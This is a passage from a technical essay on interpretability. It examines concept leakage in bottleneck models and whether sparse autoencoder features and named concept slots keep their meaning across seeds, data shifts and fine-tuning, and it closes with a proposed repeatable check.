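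Critics also object that nobody can reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the true label, which an incomplete list can't account for. A strict bottleneck's prediction follows entirely from its concept values, even when it is wrong. The leaky model offers a partial explanation of a more accurate prediction. Which model is better depends on whether a person has to answer for the individual decision.

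A harder objection to answer is that the extra information can make interventions unsafe. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't record, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the "tumour grade" unit. A clinician who corrected the grade would then disturb that information and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade. This leakage would not be benign under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, since the intervention disturbs the extra information. But the definition is hard to check because its terms are difficult to estimate for large representations, and the paper calls for better ways to measure benign leakage.

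Moving the signs of spread into a separate residual would make the correction safe, but the clinician still couldn't see them. The residual might also contain the make of the scanner or, in a hiring model, the applicant's sex. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry, since all neural networks learn them. That is true, but many people choose a concept-based model to catch shortcuts. The case for benign leakage is strongest where the residual is physically separate, where someone has measured how far predictions depend on it, and where a hidden shortcut would do little harm. A hidden shortcut in the biopsy model could harm patients, so finding a way to label the spread of the cancer would be worth more than any change to the loss.

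## Whether dimensions keep their meaning

The tests described so far examine one trained network on one set of inputs. A slot that passes them could still mean something else after fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) or retraining from a new random start, or when the inputs are photographs from another source or a different kind of text.

### Matching entries from different training runs

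Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and received the same data in the same order.

The entries of an unsupervised SAE have no fixed order, so entry 500 in one SAE doesn't correspond to entry 500 in the other. The researchers paired the entries of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, measured here by the cosine between vectors. They ran it once on the encoders' vectors and once on the decoders'. An entry counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same entry and both cosines were at least 0.7.

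Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. The share fell to 30 per cent for SAEs of about 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

An entry without a match can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The algorithm paired it with an entry that responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. Someone who searched only the second SAE could wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept.

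The threshold for a match is also lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. In the coin example, the axis u mixes both coins equally, yet its cosine with the first coin's axis is 0.71, so it would count as a match. Two random vectors in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is good evidence that two entries are related, but weaker evidence that they deserve the same name.

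### Why some entries recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Roughly half the entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of entries reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, and probably also because the SAEs were smaller.

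Removing four unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing one stable entry did. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

But the main directions spanned by the unstable entries of one SAE also accounted for most of the unstable entries in another, so these entries were not just noise. The runs found the same region of the latent space but different axes within it, which is the rotation problem again on a smaller scale. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that had 80 features in generic directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared with almost every seed, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

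More training data reduces instability up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries that strictly matched the large run rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the large run's at 5 million tokens, so it is a poor guide to whether the entries have settled. These figures should not be judged against 100 per cent, because even two full-length runs would not match completely.

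Agreement also depends on how often a concept occurs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, averaged the cosines of matched decoder vectors and got 0.80 for SAEs on Pythia 160M. The average was 0.51 for the rarest group of entries and 0.96 for the most common. The low agreement on rare concepts matters because they are often the ones a safety monitor has to detect. The 0.80 average is near the best current methods can do, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. They also found that cosines track meaning. When a language model compared written explanations of matched entries, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning, and the pairs with the lowest cosines scored 1.7.

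### Comparing trained entries with random ones

An SAE's entries can also look meaningful when training has barely shaped them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. The second froze the encoder instead. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

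The random baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the main measures. For how accurately written descriptions predicted an entry's activity, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

The soft-frozen version accounts for much of this, and it is less random than it sounds. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, so an entry could start unrelated to a meaningful direction and end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The fully frozen versions are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE and 79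 per cent for the soft-frozen one. They scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

Detection was the exception, because at one of the sparsity levels tested, the best single entry with a fully frozen decoder was as accurate as the best one in a trained SAE. Each SAE had 73,728 entries, so some were bound to match a concept by chance. Choosing the best entry afterwards is therefore a much easier test than assigning a concept to a slot in advance and checking that slot.

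Checking whether an SAE's entries reappear across seeds can reveal a fault that written descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Automatic descriptions of the entries could score well, but few entries reappeared from one seed to the next.

### Making training runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the SAE loss:

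λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

They kept every decoder vector at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds on Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the proportion of live entries that were shared from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, measured by the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used.

The penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the entries. At one setting, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live entries and the penalised one had 1,699, so the number of shared entries rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. Most of the rise in the percentage shared came from losing entries that didn't recur. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn much the same entries, but they didn't test this.

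Steering success rose from 6.3 per cent in the ordinary SAE to 13.0 per cent in the penalised one. These rates count only entries with a valid written explanation. All 300 sampled entries had one in the ordinary SAE, but only 185 did in the penalised SAE. If the other 115 counted as failures, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided losing entries by pooling several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 entries that recurred most often, and trained the result briefly. Reconstruction was almost as good as normal. But the method requires several training runs, and the final training made some entries less reproducible again.

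Another approach trains several SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar entries. Because the loss rewards agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the entries reflect something in the model.

### What labels fix and what they leave open

Named slots can be compared across runs without a matching algorithm, because "striped chest" is the same slot in every run. Madsen and colleagues present this as an advantage of Steerling-8B. Many different networks can fit the same data equally well, and explanations made after training may differ between them. Fixing the concept list beforehand gives every run the same concepts and the same way of calculating each concept's contribution, although Madsen and colleagues accept that the parameters will differ.

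A shared list doesn't guarantee that a slot encodes the same information each time. Consider two bottleneck models with the same architecture, losses and labels, trained from different seeds on the striped and plain birds of the previous section:

| Bird | First model's "striped chest" unit | Second model's "striped chest" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Striped, white throat | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Striped, dark throat | 0.91 | 0.97 |
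| Plain, white throat | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Plain, dark throat | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If all four kinds of bird are equally common, the models have the same concept loss, and both units detect stripes with an AUC of 1. But the first unit has a correlation of +0.07 with "white throat" and the second has −0.07. The concept labels determined which unit represents stripes but left how that unit encodes throats to chance. If the class label depended on the throat, a label predictor from the first model could be wrong about every bird when connected to the second model's unit.

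The two units have a correlation of 0.99 over all the birds but −1 among striped birds, so a simple comparison would miss the difference. Researchers comparing seeds should therefore examine inputs with the concept separately from inputs without it.

The numbers in this example are invented, but what a dimension encodes also differs between real runs, as it did for the unnamed unit that Mahinpei and colleagues added to a bottleneck. Testing this directly for Steerling-8B would require a second pretraining run, and Madsen and colleagues describe only one.

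### Whether a unit looks in the right place

A unit can stay accurate on familiar photographs while relying on the wrong part of them. Espinosa Zarlenga describes two studies of this problem. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen output. They found that an accurate concept unit can rely on features outside its own concept. In 2025, Raman and colleagues reported that concept representations may not reflect where in the image a concept appears.

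Both findings matter because a bird's features are correlated. If most birds with a striped chest also have a striped back, a unit can predict the chest from the back and rarely be wrong. The unit will fail on a bird that has only one of them, and a user who looks at the chest will not see why.

Editing the image is a more direct test than a saliency map. Painting over the stripes on the chest should lower the activation of the "striped chest" unit, while painting over the wing should not change it. The edit must look natural, because a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data and could change the activation for that reason.

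### New kinds of input

The relation between the chest and the back may change when the photographs come from another region, and a unit that relied on it will then change its meaning even though its weights stay the same. This kind of change in the data is called a distribution shift.

Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on birds against different backgrounds from those in training, and the models made fewer species errors than an ordinary network. This is encouraging, but the result concerns only the final label, so it doesn't show that every concept unit kept its meaning. AlignSAE's slots were less accurate on unfamiliar templates and people, and probes for pointed feet were unreliable on unfamiliar robots.

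Concept whitening has a particular weakness here, because it removes the correlations found in the training data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, whitening reduced the correlation between the original dimensions from 0.5 to zero. If those dimensions are uncorrelated on new images but have the same variances, the whitening matrix still corrects for the old correlation, so the "airplane" and "bed" axes have a correlation of −0.5. Recomputing the matrix on the new images would restore zero correlation, but it would also change what each axis measures.

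Interventions can also fail when the data shifts. Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some kinds of leakage, acknowledges the argument that leakage may severely weaken interventions under such a shift. This could happen in concept embedding models. When a user sets a concept to "present", the label predictor receives the vector cᵢ⁺, which the network computes from the image. If the image is unusual, that vector may be unlike any the predictor received in training, even though the user's correction is right. In a model with one number per concept, the predictor receives exactly 1 whenever a user corrects a concept to 1, whatever the image, although the uncorrected units may still be wrong.

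Identifying which of these faults has occurred requires measuring each concept's accuracy and the effect of correcting that concept, on both the old and the new inputs. Accuracy on shifted photographs isn't enough to tell the faults apart.

### Entries whose meaning depends on the text

In language models, an entry's apparent meaning can change from one document to the next. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied SAE entries in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). Many of these entries form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents both directions along a single line.

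One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers suggest that such pairs track whichever idea is currently active, so what they represent can change from text to text.

They tested this by steering. The model continued a text once without steering and once steered towards each end of the pair. A language model then compared each continuation with passages that had activated the two entries and judged which end it resembled, or answered "unclear". For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge answered "unclear" 2 to 5 per cent of the time when the passages came from the same text and 53 to 80 per cent of the time when they came from other texts.

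Steering therefore moved the model towards something specific in the text, but the passages from elsewhere were a poor guide to what that would be. The researchers don't rule out that each pair has one fixed but very abstract meaning. We should also expect some rise in unclear answers whenever the passages are about different subjects. Whether a pair's meaning is fixed or changes between documents, a topic name such as "casino" would mislead anyone who used it on another document.

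These directions appear to belong to the language model and not just to the SAE. When the researchers removed the space spanned by the dense entries from a late layer's activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense entries appeared.

The experiment used unsupervised entries, so it isn't a direct test of named slots. Labels from many kinds of text should make a named slot less likely to change its meaning, because the concept loss would be high wherever the meaning changed. But Madsen and colleagues measured steering in Steerling-8B with continuations of a fixed prompt, so their scores cover many concepts in one context and don't show whether the "football" direction has the same effect in a legal contract as in a news story.

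### What further training does

Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute a concept. A slot outside the model, such as one in AlignSAE, stays where it was while the model's activations move. Suppose that fine-tuning rotates two concept directions by 30 degrees and that the later layers adjust to compensate. The model's output is unchanged, but a slot that used to measure C now measures

0.87C + 0.5D

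or the same with a minus sign, depending on the direction of the rotation. Real fine-tuning will rarely produce an exact rotation, but the example shows why stable task accuracy is no evidence that an external slot still works.

Steerling-8B's slots are part of the model, so training can keep them matched to their labels. Madsen and colleagues measured them after three stages of training. Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and included the steering phases described earlier. Post-training taught the model to follow instructions, using example conversations that the Atlas annotator had labelled with concepts.

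| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between directions and names, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Mid-training improved or preserved every measure. One reason may be that the researchers extended the independence loss to also discourage the residual from overlapping with the named concepts. The independence loss rose 85 per cent during post-training, which means the named and unnamed parts overlapped more. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, because a question and its reply can differ more in their concepts than neighbouring passages of ordinary text do.

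The other measures stayed steady, but they are averages, which can hide changes in individual concepts. If half the directions gained 0.5 points and half lost 0.5, the average match with names would not change. For the reasons given earlier, neither that measure nor the concept loss would reliably show that a slot had started turning on in different passages.

The match between directions and their names also declined during pretraining, after peaking at nearly 4 in the first third of the run. More training of the same kind therefore doesn't always preserve a direction's meaning.

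All of these stages kept the concept losses for most or all of the training. Post-training dropped only the steering losses, but Madsen and colleagues report no steering scores after it, so the results don't show whether the directions still control the finished assistant. They also don't show what would happen if a customer fine-tuned the model on unlabelled text with only the ordinary language-modelling loss, which would leave no loss tying the slots to their named concepts.

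### A check that others can repeat

The same few measurements can cover all these changes. They require a fixed set of labelled inputs kept out of training, and a list of interventions and their strengths written down in advance.

The first part is to train the model from several seeds and, for each concept, compare the slot's values between runs, separately for inputs with and without the concept. The slot's AUC and the effect of the planned interventions should also be recorded for each run. Where possible, each seed should initialize the whole network, because runs that start from the same pretrained weights may hide extra information in the same way. If a slot goes wrong in 20 per cent of runs, the chance that five runs will all look sound is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten runs, it falls to about 11 per cent. When a model is too expensive to train more than once, training smaller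 copies can reveal possible problems, but it can't establish that the large model is sound.

The next step is to repeat the measurements on inputs that differ in one known way, such as new backgrounds, another camera, unfamiliar wording or a different type of document. Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell what a slot was relying on. It also helps to include inputs that separate concepts that usually occur together, for example by showing a striped back with a plain chest.

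Finally, developers should save a copy of the model before fine-tuning and apply the same interventions to both versions, on the same inputs and at the same strengths. They should record side effects as well as the change in the target concept, and use a random direction of equal length as the baseline. They should also report each concept separately and mark the rare ones, since those are the most likely to change and their changes are the easiest to miss in an average. The original labelled examples are worth keeping for as long as the model is in use, because they can be used to retrain a slot that fails.
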